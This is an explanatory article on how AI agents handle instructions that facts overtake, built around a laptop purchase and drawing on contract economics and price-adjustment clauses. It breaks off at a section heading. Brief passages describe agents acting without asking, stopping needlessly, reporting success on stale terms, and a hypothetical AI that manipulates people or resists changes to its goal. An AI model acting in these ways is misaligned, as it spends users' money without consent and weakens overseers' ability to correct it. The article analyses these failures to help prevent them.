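# How AI agents should act when facts change after they are instructed

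## Why an instruction can go out of date

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that takes actions for a person or firm, such as placing orders, sending messages, editing files or booking travel. The person or firm that gives the instructions is the user, or the "principal" in law and economics. The agent acts on an instruction some time after the user gives it. In between, prices move, stock runs out, deadlines shift and people change their minds, so an instruction that made sense when the user wrote it may no longer make sense when the agent carries it out.

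Suppose that on Monday a user tells an AI agent to buy 40 laptops from a named supplier by Friday, at about $1,000 each and for at most $45,000 in total. On Wednesday, before the agent has placed an order, the supplier quotes $1,080 each. The total would be $43,200, which is $1,800 under the limit but about $3,200 more than the user expected. Buying the laptops would not break any explicit limit, but the price the user had in mind on Monday no longer holds.

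The laptop price is what economists call a contingency, a fact that affects the outcome but that nobody knows for certain when the user gives the instruction. A contingency resolves when it becomes settled and knowable, as the price did on Wednesday. The agent can now respond in three ways.

The agent can commit, which means carrying out the instruction as given in a way that is hard to undo. Here it would order the laptops at $1,080 each, and the user would owe $43,200. The laptops would probably arrive on time, but a user who would have objected to the price would learn of it from the invoice and could then do only what the supplier's returns policy allows.

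It can renegotiate, which means seeking changed terms from the counterparty, the other side of the deal. It might ask for the $1,000 price, or offer to take the laptops in two batches in return for $1,040. This could save the user up to $3,200. It also uses up part of the two days that remain, and the supplier may sell the stock to someone else in the meantime. (The word is a little loose at this stage, since the two sides have no contract yet. It also covers reopening a price that both have already agreed, which is harder.)

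Or the agent can escalate by sending the user the new quote and total and asking them to decide. This takes a minute of the user's attention and delays the purchase until they answer. If the user is on a plane until Friday night, the agent will miss the deadline if it waits for an answer.

An agent can combine these options. A sensible human buyer would quite likely ask the supplier to hold the quote until Thursday noon and write to the boss in the meantime. But waiting is also a decision, because by Friday the agent will either have placed the order or not.

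"Escalation" means different things in contracts and in research on AI agents. In a contract, an escalation clause changes a price by a formula when a named event occurs, such as a rise in a published index of steel prices. Such a clause could raise the price of the laptops from $1,000 to $1,080 without anyone deciding anything. "Price-adjustment clause" is a less confusing name for it. Researchers who study AI agents use "escalation" to mean handing a decision back. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) sorts users' complaints about agents into 23 categories, including under-escalation, where the agent takes a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking, and over-escalation, where it stops to ask when it should have continued. Under-escalation made up 4.2% of the 6,623 failures drawn from Reddit posts, and over-escalation 1.2%. These shares depend on what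 people choose to post about. When the researchers showed concrete scenarios to 73 experienced users, how often those users had met each failure bore almost no relation to how common it was on Reddit (a rank correlation of 0.03).

### What can change

The $1,080 quote could have come about in more than one way, and the difference matters to the agent.

The supplier may have raised its price on Wednesday morning because a shipment was late, in which case the world changed after the user gave the instruction. Or the supplier may have charged $1,080 since last month, and the user was going by an old invoice. In that case, the instruction was already out of date when the user typed it, and only the agent's knowledge changed between Monday and Wednesday.

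Now suppose the quote comes in at exactly $1,000, but the user's firm froze hiring on Tuesday and needs only 31 laptops. The user's wishes have changed, so the instruction is wrong even though it matches every fact the agent can check with the supplier.

An agent finds out about each kind of change differently. It can catch a price rise by asking the supplier again just before it orders. It can learn of a hiring freeze only from the user or from something the user has written and given it access to. It could have discovered a false belief about last month's price on Monday by asking for a quote straight away.

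The cause also affects what the agent can do next. If a supplier offered $1,000 on Monday and raised the price on Wednesday, the agent can cite the earlier offer when bargaining. A supplier whose list price has been $1,080 for a month has no particular reason to lower it. If the change is in how many laptops the firm needs, bargaining over the price doesn't address the problem.

One kind of change can also cause another. A user who had no view on buying 37 laptops before Wednesday may hear about the new price and decide that 37 are enough, because they cost $39,960 and keep the bill under $40,000.

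Users do complain about agents that carry on with a task after the facts have changed. Mittal and colleagues have a category for the agent that "holds a plan that events invalidated", which accounts for 35 of their 6,623 failures, or 0.5%. This low share is weak evidence that the problem is rare. Much of their material comes from coding forums, where an agent often works on files that few other people are changing, whereas a buyer deals with a supplier who can change prices at any time. Users also post only about failures they notice, and they may not notice that an agent bought on stale terms, because it delivered what they asked for. In the scenario study, each of the 23 failures, including this one, had been encountered by at least some participants.

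### An instruction as an incomplete contract

Economists and lawyers have spent decades studying the same difficulty in agreements between people. A complete contract would specify what each side must do and what it gets in every possible state of the world, but in practice hardly anyone can write one. An incomplete contract has no term for some of the things that might happen.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a buyer who promises $200 for 100 pounds of peas, to be delivered next Tuesday. The contract states the goods, quantity, price and date, but leaves out some of what the two sides meant. If a hurricane wipes out the pea crop, they probably did not mean that the grower must deliver anyway, and if the peas arrive rotten, the buyer did not mean to pay. Contracts have such gaps because people cannot foresee everything, find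 it too costly to write everything down, or prefer to settle some matters later, when they know more.

The same paper applies the argument to AI. Designers often train AI systems with a reward function, a formula that scores what the system does, and the formula leaves things out for much the same reasons that a contract does. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call this "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They are writing about what designers specify in training, but a user's instruction seems even more like a contract, since it is a few lines of ordinary language about a particular job.

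The laptop instruction is better than most because it specifies a product, a quantity, a rough price, a seller, a date and a ceiling. But it doesn't cover what to do if the supplier has only 36 laptops in stock, has replaced the model with a newer one at the same price, or offers 10% off in exchange for delivery next Monday. A more careful user could have covered any one of these in a sentence, but covering all of them and twenty others would take longer than buying the laptops.

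An instruction is easier to change than a contract. The parties to a contract generally have to agree before either can change it, but a user can rewrite an instruction alone, with one message, until the agent has committed. Filling a gap in the instruction on Wednesday therefore takes almost no effort if the user can be reached. Once the agent places the order, there is also an agreement with the supplier, which the user can't change alone.

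Human and AI agents also differ in their interests. Economists assume that a human agent has interests of their own, such as an easier afternoon or a commission, and much of contract theory is about paying people so that they serve the principal anyway. An AI agent in principle has only the goal that people give it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept this but point out that any difference between the stated goal and the intended one still creates a conflict between the agent and the principal. An agent that treats "40 laptops, by Friday, under $45,000" as the whole goal will pay $1,080 each and report success, even with no commission from the supplier.

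### Accepted risks and gaps

Some unwelcome events are not a reason to stop and reconsider an instruction. Suppose a woman asks a friend to buy her a non-refundable train ticket to the coast for Saturday. She knows it might rain, but she wants that ticket because it costs half as much as a refundable one. The friend buys it on Thursday, and on Saturday it pours. The trip is a failure, but nobody did anything wrong, because rain was an accepted risk, meaning a possible bad outcome that she agreed to bear when she gave the instruction. Even if the forecast had turned bad on Wednesday, the friend should still have bought the ticket.

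Now suppose that on Wednesday an oil spill closes the beach. She never thought about oil spills, and her request neither covers one nor puts the risk of one on her. An event that an instruction leaves open in this way is a gap. A friend who buys the ticket anyway because she asked for it has misunderstood the request.

Some contingencies in the laptop example are easy to classify. The instruction provides for a quote of $1,150 per laptop, because 40 laptops would then cost $46,000, which is more than the agent may spend. A price cut the week after the order is more or less an accepted risk, because anyone who wants laptops by Friday gives up the chance of a better price later. The instruction has a gap if the model is discontinued.

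The $1,080 quote is harder to judge. The user wrote "about $1,000" and set a ceiling that works out to $1,125 a laptop. A user unwilling to pay more than $1,000 each would presumably have set the ceiling at $40,000, so this user may have accepted the risk of a moderate rise. But the user may instead have left room for sales tax and delivery, or copied the figure from a form that the finance department approved. In those cases, the ceiling limits what the agent may spend but is poor evidence of what the user would be content to spend.

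The right reading depends on what the user had in mind on Monday, not on the wording alone. If the user had written "prices are jumping around, just get them", the rise would be an accepted risk. If the user took the $1,000 figure from last year's invoice and never considered that it might change, the rise is a gap in the instruction, even though the total is under the ceiling.

The distinction therefore depends on which risks the user accepted at the start, regardless of how large the loss turns out to be. This is easy to forget in hindsight, when almost any bad outcome feels like one that nobody agreed to. An agent that mistakes an accepted risk for a gap will keep asking questions the user has already answered, while one that makes the opposite mistake will spend the user's money on a guess.

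### Longer tasks and longer waits

When an AI system could do only a few minutes' work at a time, the user was usually still at the keyboard when it finished, and little had time to change. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of tasks they can complete. It defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model completes in half of attempts, measured by how long a skilled human would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes on a set of largely software tasks. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours on this set are unreliable. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models' abilities relevant to AI research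 are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

According to METR, the hours in such a figure measure how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work alone, though people often read them that way. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person would. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) adds that the measure doesn't show how long anyone can safely leave an agent unattended, partly because many uses require an agent to succeed more than half the time.

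A skilled buyer could complete the laptop purchase with less than an hour of actual work, but it runs from Monday to Friday because the supplier takes time to answer. The facts behind the instruction can change at any point during that week. Zhu and Cai treat this persistence over time as separate from how much authority the user delegates and how directly the agent's actions affect live systems. Stale instructions are a much greater risk with a mediocre agent that has a company card and a week to use it than with a brilliant agent doing a ten-minute job in a test environment.

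Suppose the purchase depends on five facts (price, stock, delivery date, headcount and budget), and each has a 2% chance of changing on any given day, independently of the others. The chance that none of them changes within an hour is more than 99.5%. Over the four days from Monday to Friday, it falls to 0.98^20, or about 67%, so there is about a one in three chance that something the user relied on will change before the deadline. The 2% is invented, but for any small daily rate, the chance that at least one fact changes grows roughly with the number of facts times the number of days.

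A user who trusts a more capable agent with a longer job gives it one instruction instead of several, and so has fewer occasions to check the current situation. Users seem to be delegating more. Mittal and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which the share of interactions where users delegated a whole task to the company's coding agent rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% that August.

A long time horizon is weak evidence that an agent will cope when things change during a task. METR describes the tasks it uses to measure time horizons as self-contained and well specified, with clear criteria for success, and says that agents did worse on messier tasks. A supplier who changes the price on Wednesday makes a task messier in this way.

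## What to settle in the instruction and what to leave open

When the user writes the laptop order on Monday, they can fix each term, for instance by naming the exact model, or leave it open until someone knows which models the supplier has in stock. If the user fixes a term, the agent knows exactly what to do, but the choice is based on what the user knew on Monday. Leaving it open allows the choice to reflect Wednesday's facts, but the user has to trust whoever makes it then.

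Economists have studied this choice in employment. In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, Simon (1951) modeled when two people would rather agree on a job in advance and when one of them would rather take orders from the other.

### Authority to choose later

Under a sales contract, a seller promises a particular thing at a particular price. Under an employment contract, a worker accepts a wage and lets the boss pick the task later, from a set of tasks the worker is willing to do. The boss has authority only within that set, so a clerk who lets the boss choose between typing and filing can still refuse to clean the gutters. The clerk also cares which task the boss picks, whereas someone who sells a fridge doesn't care how the buyer uses it.

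In Simon's model, the boss gets F₁(x) − a₁w from task x at wage w, and the worker gets F₂(x) + a₂w. F₁ is the value of the task to the boss. F₂ is zero or negative because the task is a burden to the worker, and a₁ and a₂ are positive numbers that convert money into satisfaction. Each side gets zero if they make no deal. Multiplying the boss's payoff by a₂ and the worker's by a₁, then adding them, cancels the wage and leaves a joint total, T(x) = a₂F₁(x) + a₁F₂(x). If both sides know every value in advance, they should agree on the task with the highest T and negotiate the wage, which is a sales contract and requires no authority.

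If the values are uncertain when they sign, a sales contract commits them to the task with the highest expected T. Under an employment contract, the boss waits until the values are known and then picks the task with the highest F₁. The boss no longer has a reason to consider T, because the wage is already settled and the worker's burden doesn't affect the boss.

A shop owner wants help on Saturday. Stocktaking is worth $200 to her and is an $80 burden to the worker. Serving at the counter is a $100 burden, and is worth $300 to her if the day is busy and $60 if it is quiet, which are equally likely. With a₁ and a₂ set to 1, everything is in dollars. A contract that fixes the task on Friday should name stocktaking, which yields a joint gain of $120, while the counter yields $80 on average. If the owner can choose on Saturday morning, she will pick the counter on a busy day, for a joint gain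 of $200, and stocktaking on a quiet one, for $120, which averages $160. If they split the gains evenly, she pays $30 more for the right to decide on Saturday, as the wage rises from $140 to $170, but each side's expected gain still rises from $60 to $80.

| Value of the counter to the owner (busy / quiet) | Burden of the counter on the worker | Joint gain if they fix the task on Friday | Joint gain if the owner chooses on Saturday |
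|---|---|---|---|
| $300 / $60 | $100 | $120 | $160 |
| $360 / $0 | $100 | $120 | $190 |
| $190 / $170 | $100 | $120 | $120 |
| $300 / $60 | $220 | $120 | $100 |

Authority becomes more valuable as uncertainty grows and is worthless near certainty. In the last row, authority does harm. The owner still sends the worker to the counter on busy days because that brings her $100 more than stocktaking, although it costs the worker $140 more. They would do better to leave the counter out of the job. In general, if a is the task they would otherwise fix, adding task b to the set is worthwhile when a₂(F₁(b) − F₁(a)) + a₁(F₂(b) − F₂(a)) is positive on average across the cases in which the boss would switch to b.

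The owner could promise to take the worker's burden into account. If the worker believed her, they would not need to limit the set, but the contract doesn't bind her to the promise once they have agreed on the wage. Her best reason to keep it is that workers who trust a boss will accept lower pay next time.

Simon compares authority with a contract fixed in advance. Raith (2023) generalises Simon's theory and compares employment with sequential spot contracting, in which the two sides make a new deal each time a need arises. In the last row of the table, two sides who made a new deal each Saturday morning would always agree on stocktaking and keep the joint $120, as long as haggling cost nothing.

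An instruction to an AI agent can fix the act, as in "Buy 40 of this model", or leave it open within a set, as in "Buy 40 suitable laptops". In the second case the agent makes the choice, whereas Simon gives it to the boss. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, describes authority as the right to pick a decision from an allowed set, and either a user or an agent can hold that right.

### Gaps that nobody chose

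Users also leave terms open without meaning to. Tirole lists three reasons economists usually give for gaps in contracts, and all three apply to the laptop order.

Like the parties to any contract, the user can't foresee everything, and writing down everything they can foresee would take too long. The user may never imagine that another company will buy the supplier on Tuesday and close its business accounts, and won't bother to list all the ways a delivery can arrive late or incomplete.

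Some conditions are easy to write but hard for a court or an auditor to verify. If the instruction is "Switch supplier if this one seems unreliable", nobody who reads the agent's log a month later can establish whether the supplier seemed unreliable. "Switch supplier if this one hasn't confirmed delivery by noon on Thursday" is easier to verify, because it depends only on whether the confirmation arrived by the deadline.

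Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that people also sometimes leave a contingency out on purpose, because raising it would reveal private information. A supplier who knows that a model is about to be discontinued has little reason to propose a clause about it. The user has private information too, such as the $45,000 ceiling, which belongs in the instruction to the agent but not in any message the agent sends to the supplier.

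### Who decides what the words leave open

Residual control is economists' term for the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. Grossman and Hart, in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights, which cover the rest. When listing every right is costly, it may be best for one party to buy all the residual rights, a purchase that Grossman and Hart define as ownership. The other party loses those rights, which distorts its behavior.

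Tirole illustrates the point with a research unit that is trying to invent something worth V to a customer. Neither can describe the invention beforehand. If the customer owns the invention, she can use it for free, and the unit has no financial reason to do more than the minimum. If the unit owns it, the two bargain once it exists. They are usually assumed to split its value equally, so the unit earns V/2 and tries harder, though not as hard as it would for the full V.

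A user normally has residual control over an AI agent, because the user can send a new instruction at any time. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole that separates formal authority, the right to choose, from real authority, the capacity to put a choice into practice. A user can have the first without the second. On Wednesday the agent has read the supplier's stock list and the user hasn't. If the agent writes only that "the order needs a small change", the user will probably approve whatever it proposes.

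A third company may also limit what the agent can do. The supplier's web shop might forbid automated purchases, even though the user could log in and buy the same laptops by hand. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether a user may let software operate the user's own account. They call the authority to do so a delegation right and define it narrowly. The user can revoke it, the agent acts as the user's representative and not as a new account holder, and the agent may do only what the account already permits.

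The model has three parties: the user, the company that provides the agent, and the platform. Each invests before they bargain. The user sets up workflows and preferences, the provider adapts the agent to the platform, and the platform builds its security. They then divide the gains according to the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the three could join.

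Control affects the split, as an invented example shows. Suppose the user, the provider and the platform together create $120, and that both the user and the provider are needed to create anything. If the platform can shut the agent out, the user and the provider can create nothing without it, and each of the three gets $40. If the user has a protected right to delegate, and the user and the provider could create $60 without the platform, the platform gets $20 and the other two get $50 each. A user who expects $50 rather than $40 has more reason to spend an afternoon setting up the agent.

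But the provider doesn't bear all the harm its agent can do, such as overloading the platform or exposing other people's data. Zhang and Xu therefore analyse a third arrangement, certified delegation. The platform must admit any agent that meets verifiable requirements, including explicit authorisation, an audit trail and limits on how fast it sends requests, but may refuse all others. In their simulations this wastes less value than giving either side full control, though they present the simulations as illustrations, not estimates of any real dispute. In their analysis, platform control looks better where privacy and harm to third parties matter most, and user control looks better where most of the value comes from the agent and the user's own preparation.

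Certification works only if someone can verify the requirements, so terms that are hard to check are a problem here too. Whatever the rules turn out to be, a user can't give an agent discretion that the platform doesn't allow. If the web shop bars agents, the user has to specify in the laptop instruction who will place the order.

### How much detail is worth writing

Construction projects raise a similar question about plans. In *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, Bajari and Tadelis (2001) model a buyer who can either pay for a comprehensive design at the start or face costly renegotiation when the plans prove incomplete. Under a fixed-price contract, the builder keeps any savings and so tries to hold costs down, but the two sides have to renegotiate the price when the plans change. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer reimburses the builder's costs and adds a fee, so the builder has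 less reason to economise, but changes are easier to make. Bajari and Tadelis show that cost-plus contracts are better for more complex projects.

*Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2004) found that the cost of changing course significantly affected contractors' bids in highway repair, where buyers often change a contract after awarding it. *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2009), a study of private building contracts in Northern California from 1995 to 2000, suggests that auctions may perform poorly when projects are complex and the design is incomplete, and that an auction can stop the buyer from using the contractor's expertise in the design.

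The comparison carries over to AI agents only in part. A fixed price makes a builder work harder because the builder keeps the savings. An AI agent keeps no savings, so settling its instructions in advance doesn't make it work harder. The remaining tradeoff is between planning more now and adapting more later.

As a rough test, a clause is worth writing if the time it takes to write is less than the time it would save multiplied by the chance that the user will need it. If a sentence about short stock takes one minute to write, and an unplanned shortage would lead to half an hour of messages and delay, the sentence is worth writing when the chance of a shortage is above 1 in 30. A firm that reuses the instruction for 50 orders writes the sentence only once, so a chance above 1 in 1,500 per order is enough.

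### Stating values instead of events

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, think that economists rely too heavily on the idea that people can't describe the future. The usual models assume that the parties can work out what a contract is likely to be worth to them, whatever they fail to foresee, because otherwise they couldn't choose between contracts rationally. Maskin and Tirole argue that if the parties can do that, they can write a contract about payoffs now and fill in the physical details later.

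In a simple case, with figures added, a buyer will need one particular good next month, worth $1,200 to her, but nobody can yet say what it will be. Any other good will be worthless to her. The two sides agree that the seller will name a good when the time comes, and that the buyer will either accept it and pay $1,200 or reject it and pay nothing. The seller can earn money only by naming the right good. They can share the gain beforehand, perhaps by having the seller pay the buyer $200. Although neither side has described the good, the outcome is as efficient as if they had.

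If the value is also unknown at the start, the parties need some way to get honest reports of it. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, sets out a procedure of announcements and challenges. For example, a buyer who learns that the good is worth $1,200 to them might announce $1,000 to get a lower price. If the seller challenges this, the buyer must pay a fine and choose between no trade and a purchase at $1,100. Someone who really valued the good at $1,000 would refuse to trade, so a buyer who accepts exposes the lie. If the challenge fails, the seller pays a fine twice as large. A buyer who expects this announces the true value from the start.

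The seller's fine is a weak point. It has to go to an outsider, because a buyer who stood to receive it would pretend to be honest. But just before the seller pays, both parties would rather cancel the fine and share the money. *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), by Oliver Hart and John Moore, answers Maskin and Tirole with a model meant to put incomplete contracts on a rigorous footing. According to Maskin, the argument depends on the parties being unable to commit not to renegotiate. He replies that the fine could be replaced by a gamble in which the seller is equally likely to pay the buyer a large sum or receive one. A risk-averse seller would dread this, while the buyer would gain nothing from it on average.

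Other replies concern whether real people could use such a procedure. *Subgame-perfect implementation under information perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) proves that the mechanism on which Maskin modelled his can fail to produce honest reports when shared knowledge of the facts is even slightly imperfect. *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2017) reports a laboratory test in which that mechanism failed to induce truth-telling in a substantial number of cases, even when both sides knew the good's value. *Unforeseen Contingencies* (Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli) models people who can compute their expected payoffs but face circumstances too intricate for any agreement to describe, even approximately. Maskin grants that it may be too much to expect people to forecast their payoffs so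 well.

These replies seriously weaken the case for two traders using the procedure. The underlying idea works better between a user and an AI agent, since an agent with no stake in the outcome has no reason to misreport values and so doesn't need fines to keep it honest. The user can write, "A laptop that arrives by Friday is worth up to $1,125 to us, and one that arrives next week about $1,000." If the supplier then offers a choice between $1,080 for Friday and $930 for next week, the agent can compare a gain of $45 with a gain of $70 and accept the delay, even though the order doesn't mention discounts for late delivery.

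The user's figures may be wrong. If 12 new employees start on Monday and can't work without a laptop, a week's delay costs far more than $125 a machine, but the agent will follow the bad figure without questioning it.

Maskin and Tirole also give cases in which describing things in advance does matter. In one, a widget comes out blue if the worker made an effort and red if he shirked. Colour affects nobody's payoff, so it can't help the parties set his pay unless they put it in the contract. Records of how an agent worked often don't affect anyone's payoff either, so a user who wants a copy of every quote the agent rejected should ask for it on Monday.

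### What law and custom add

Most gaps in agreements between people cause no trouble because neither side treats the written words as the whole agreement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that is rewarded for moving boxes across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward depends only on boxes. A human mover paid by the box walks around the vase. She knows she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed, so she reads her contract as if it had a term about breakages. Such implied terms are supplied formally by courts and informally by custom.

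The central argument of "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" is that AI systems lack the outside support that makes incomplete contracts workable between people. The paper considers writing a community's rules into an AI as impossible as writing a complete contract. It instead proposes an AI that can predict which actions people would condemn in the situation at hand and count that against those actions. For example, a robot moving boxes of equipment that trauma patients need urgently should probably let a vase in its path break.

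On Thursday the laptop supplier might offer 40 refurbished machines of the same model for $850 each. The offer meets every written term. In most offices, a human buyer would understand that the boss meant new laptops, but a charity that always buys refurbished ones would welcome the offer. Unlike the robot, an agent built on a language model has learned many general customs from text, so it may well notice the problem. But it can learn this firm's habits only from past orders or from the user.

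Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also warn about terms that are easy to measure. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test practice and less creative problem-solving. Similarly, an agent given only a price and a date may give up anything the user didn't mention, such as the warranty.

### How an AI agent differs from an employee

In Simon's model, the worker keeps a task out of the set because it is a burden. An AI agent that doesn't mind which laptops it buys has an F₂ of zero for every act. Choosing later can then never do worse than choosing now, as long as whoever chooses later knows what the user wants. Under that assumption, the user should apparently leave everything open.

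Suppose buying the named laptop is worth a net $8,000 to the user, and a newer model is worth $12,000 if it runs the firm's software and $2,000 if it doesn't, with both cases equally likely. A perfectly informed agent that could choose between them would earn the user $10,000 on average. If the agent misjudges compatibility with probability q, the average falls to $10,000 − $5,000q, so letting the agent choose is better than fixing the laptop in the instruction only if q is below 40%. If an incompatible laptop would instead cost the firm $20,000, the average becomes $10,000 − $16,000q, and q must be below 12.5%. So a loyal agent should be allowed fewer options as mistakes become more likely or more expensive.

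Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't fully assume that an AI will be loyal. They call it "weakly strategic" if it merely pursues a stated goal that differs from the intended one, and "strongly strategic" if it might manipulate people or resist changes to its goal. They treat the second case as more speculative. In that case, people might in effect have to compensate the system for giving up its original goal, much as one party to a contract pays another to accept new terms. A user then couldn't rely on a single message to correct a bad instruction.

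They also point out that developers can in theory override a system's goal, which nobody can do to an employee. But this is little help to the user, who usually isn't the developer. If the provider updates the model on Wednesday, the agent may interpret "suitable laptops" differently on Thursday, although the user hasn't changed a word. Terms left to the agent's discretion are the most likely to be reinterpreted this way.

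Twenty copies of one agent, given the same vague order and the same facts, will tend to make the same mistake, whereas twenty human buyers would misread the order in different ways and some would ask about it. A clause that a firm reuses across many orders is therefore worth more care than one for a single purchase, because its errors, like its benefits, are repeated across those orders.

### Sorting the terms of the laptop order

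Simon extended his model to contracts with many terms. *雇用契約は売買契約とどう違うのか* (鵜野, 2020), a Japanese review of Simon's paper, explains that the two sides should fix a term when their interests clash sharply over it or when they are fairly sure of the best value. Otherwise, they should let whichever side loses more from a poor choice decide. With an AI agent, that side would always be the user, so the rule needs adjusting for what the user and the agent will each know.

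The user should fix a term if the right answer is already clear, or if a wrong one would do serious harm. A term should be conditional if the user can name the event, someone can check afterwards whether it happened, and it is likely enough to justify the time spent writing the condition. The agent can have discretion over a term if it will know more when it has to choose and the user could accept the worst choice the wording allows. The user should keep every other decision and say so in the instruction.

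| Term | Treatment | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | Fix | "Never spend more than $45,000, including tax and delivery." |
| Condition | Fix | "New machines only, with the standard warranty." |
| Unit price | Make conditional | "Up to $1,100 each, all in, go ahead. Above that, ask me." |
| Short stock | Make conditional | "If they have 35 to 39, buy those and tell me." |
| Replaced model | Make conditional | "The newer version is fine if it costs no more and runs our software." |
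| Delivery | Leave to the agent | "Any time before Friday evening, in as many parcels as they like." |
| Change of supplier | Keep for the user | "Don't buy from anyone else without asking me." |

With this wording, the agent can accept the $1,080 quote on Wednesday without asking, as long as it includes tax and delivery. A fixed price limit is enough for a purchase that takes a week, but a year-long supply contract might need a formula that adjusts the price as costs change. The instruction still doesn't cover a supplier that has closed its business accounts, or a hiring freeze that cuts the number of laptops to 31. The user could add a sentence for either, but by the one-in-30 test, the closed accounts probably aren't worth including.

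## Terms that adjust by themselves

With a flat limit of $1,100 a laptop, the agent may pay $1,080 no matter why the price rose. The supplier gets the extra money whether its components became more expensive or it noticed that the buyer was in a hurry. A price-adjustment clause is narrower because it automatically allows an increase only if the increase has a specified cause.

Suppose the user's firm signed a one-year agreement with the laptop supplier in March, and the agreement contains this clause:

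> The price is $1,000 per laptop, based on the component price index for March. Seventy per cent of the price rises or falls in proportion to that index, and the rest is fixed. The price stays at $1,000 unless the formula changes it by more than 5%, and it cannot change by more than 10%. Whoever wants a change must send the other side the index figures at least two days before delivery.

On Monday the user tells the agent to pay what the agreement allows, instead of setting a flat limit. On Wednesday the supplier quotes $1,080, and the index is 10% higher than it was in March.

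### The parts of the clause

The trigger is the event that activates the clause. It can be a date or a change in costs of more than a set percentage, according to *Energy and infrastructure project risks around escalation*, a guide by the law firm White & Case. The laptop clause has the second kind of trigger, because it takes effect only when the formula moves the price by more than 5%.

The two sides must also decide whether to measure costs by what the supplier actually spends or by an index, a published figure that tracks the average price of some class of goods. Using actual costs compensates the supplier more accurately, but the supplier has to show the buyer its accounts and has less reason to look for cheaper components, as in a cost-plus building contract. With an index, a supplier that buys memory chips for less than the indexed price keeps the difference, and one that pays more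 bears the loss.

An index is also easier to verify, because neither side controls it. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Price Adjustment Guide for Contracting Parties*, firms use the bureau's producer price indexes, which measure the prices producers receive, to adjust agreements worth trillions of dollars over their lifetimes. Statistics Canada's *Price Adjustment Guide for Contract Escalation* says that contracts for construction and industrial products often use producer indexes, while wages and pensions more often follow the consumer price index.

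The base date is the date from which the clause measures changes. It should match the date of the costs behind the original price, which may be earlier than the signature. In the 1999 standard construction contracts from FIDIC, an international federation of consulting engineers, the base date is 28 days before the deadline for bids, according to the International Bar Association's *Unforeseen circumstances and contract rebalancing* (2025). If the laptop supplier worked out its $1,000 price in January and the index rose 4% before March, a March base date leaves the supplier to absorb that 4%.

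The fixed share is the part of the price that does not change. It can represent costs largely unrelated to components, such as the supplier's office rent, and it leaves the supplier with some of the risk. FIDIC's 2017 guidance sets it at 10% unless the parties choose otherwise, according to a presentation on Development Asia, so the 30% in the laptop clause is fairly favorable to the buyer.

A threshold spares both sides from adjusting for small changes, and a cap limits how much the buyer can lose. Freshfields' *Dealing with supply cost volatility on major projects* (2022) describes another limit, which is to hold the price for a set period and adjust it only if an excusable delay pushes the work past that period.

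The laptop clause also lowers the price when components get cheaper. If it allowed only increases, the supplier would be protected from rising component costs and would keep all the savings from falling ones. The buyer might still accept that in return for a lower starting price, but Freshfields considers a clause that allows both increases and decreases a more balanced way to share the risk.

The last part covers notice and proof. Without a notice period, the supplier could wait until the invoice to invoke the clause, when it is too late for the buyer to look elsewhere. For an index clause, the proof is the published figures for the two dates. A clause based on actual costs requires invoices, and White & Case advises parties to settle whether and how the supplier must show that its costs differ from its original estimate.

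### The formula

FIDIC's formula gives a multiplier for each payment period:

Pₙ = a + b(Lₙ/L₀) + c(Eₙ/E₀) + d(Mₙ/M₀) + …

The buyer pays the original value of the work multiplied by Pₙ. In the formula, a is the fixed share of the price, and b, c and d are the weights of labour, equipment and materials. L, E and M are the indexes for those costs, with the subscript 0 for their values at the base date and n for their values in the current period. The fixed share and the weights add up to 1, so if no index moves, Pₙ is 1 and the price stays the same.

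Howard Kennedy, another law firm, calls the formula crude but fast and reasonably credible. The Development Asia presentation warns that it may pay a contractor too little or too much, depending on the costs and weights the parties choose. FIDIC's adjustment clause is also optional, applying only if the parties fill in a schedule of indexes. Fenwick Elliott's *Inflation and Adjustment for Changes in Cost* notes that in November 2022 FIDIC moved the formula from the General Conditions of its 2017 contracts to the Special Conditions.

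The laptop clause has only one index, with a weight of 0.7. With the index up 10%, the new price is

$1,000 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 1.10) = $1,070.

This is a 7% rise, which is more than the 5% threshold and less than the 10% cap, so it takes effect.

| Change in the component index | Price from the formula | Price after the threshold and cap | Cost of 40 laptops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up 5% | $1,035 | $1,000 | $40,000 |
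| Up 10% | $1,070 | $1,070 | $42,800 |
| Up 20% | $1,140 | $1,100 | $44,000 |
| Down 10% | $930 | $930 | $37,200 |

The clause therefore authorises $42,800, but the supplier wants $43,200. The extra $10 per laptop, or $400 in total, is outside the clause even though the order would still cost less than the user's $45,000 ceiling. The agent can send the supplier the calculation and ask for $1,070 per laptop. If the supplier refuses, the user hasn't authorised the agent to accept the extra $400.

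A formula also needs a rule for lateness, since prices may rise before a late supplier delivers. Under FIDIC's 2017 contracts, a contractor who misses the deadline gets an adjustment based on the index from shortly before the deadline or the current one, whichever is better for the owner. Under a similar rule, if the laptop supplier missed Friday's deadline, the firm would still pay $1,070 if the index rose another 5% before delivery, and would pay less if it fell.

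### The house buyer's clause

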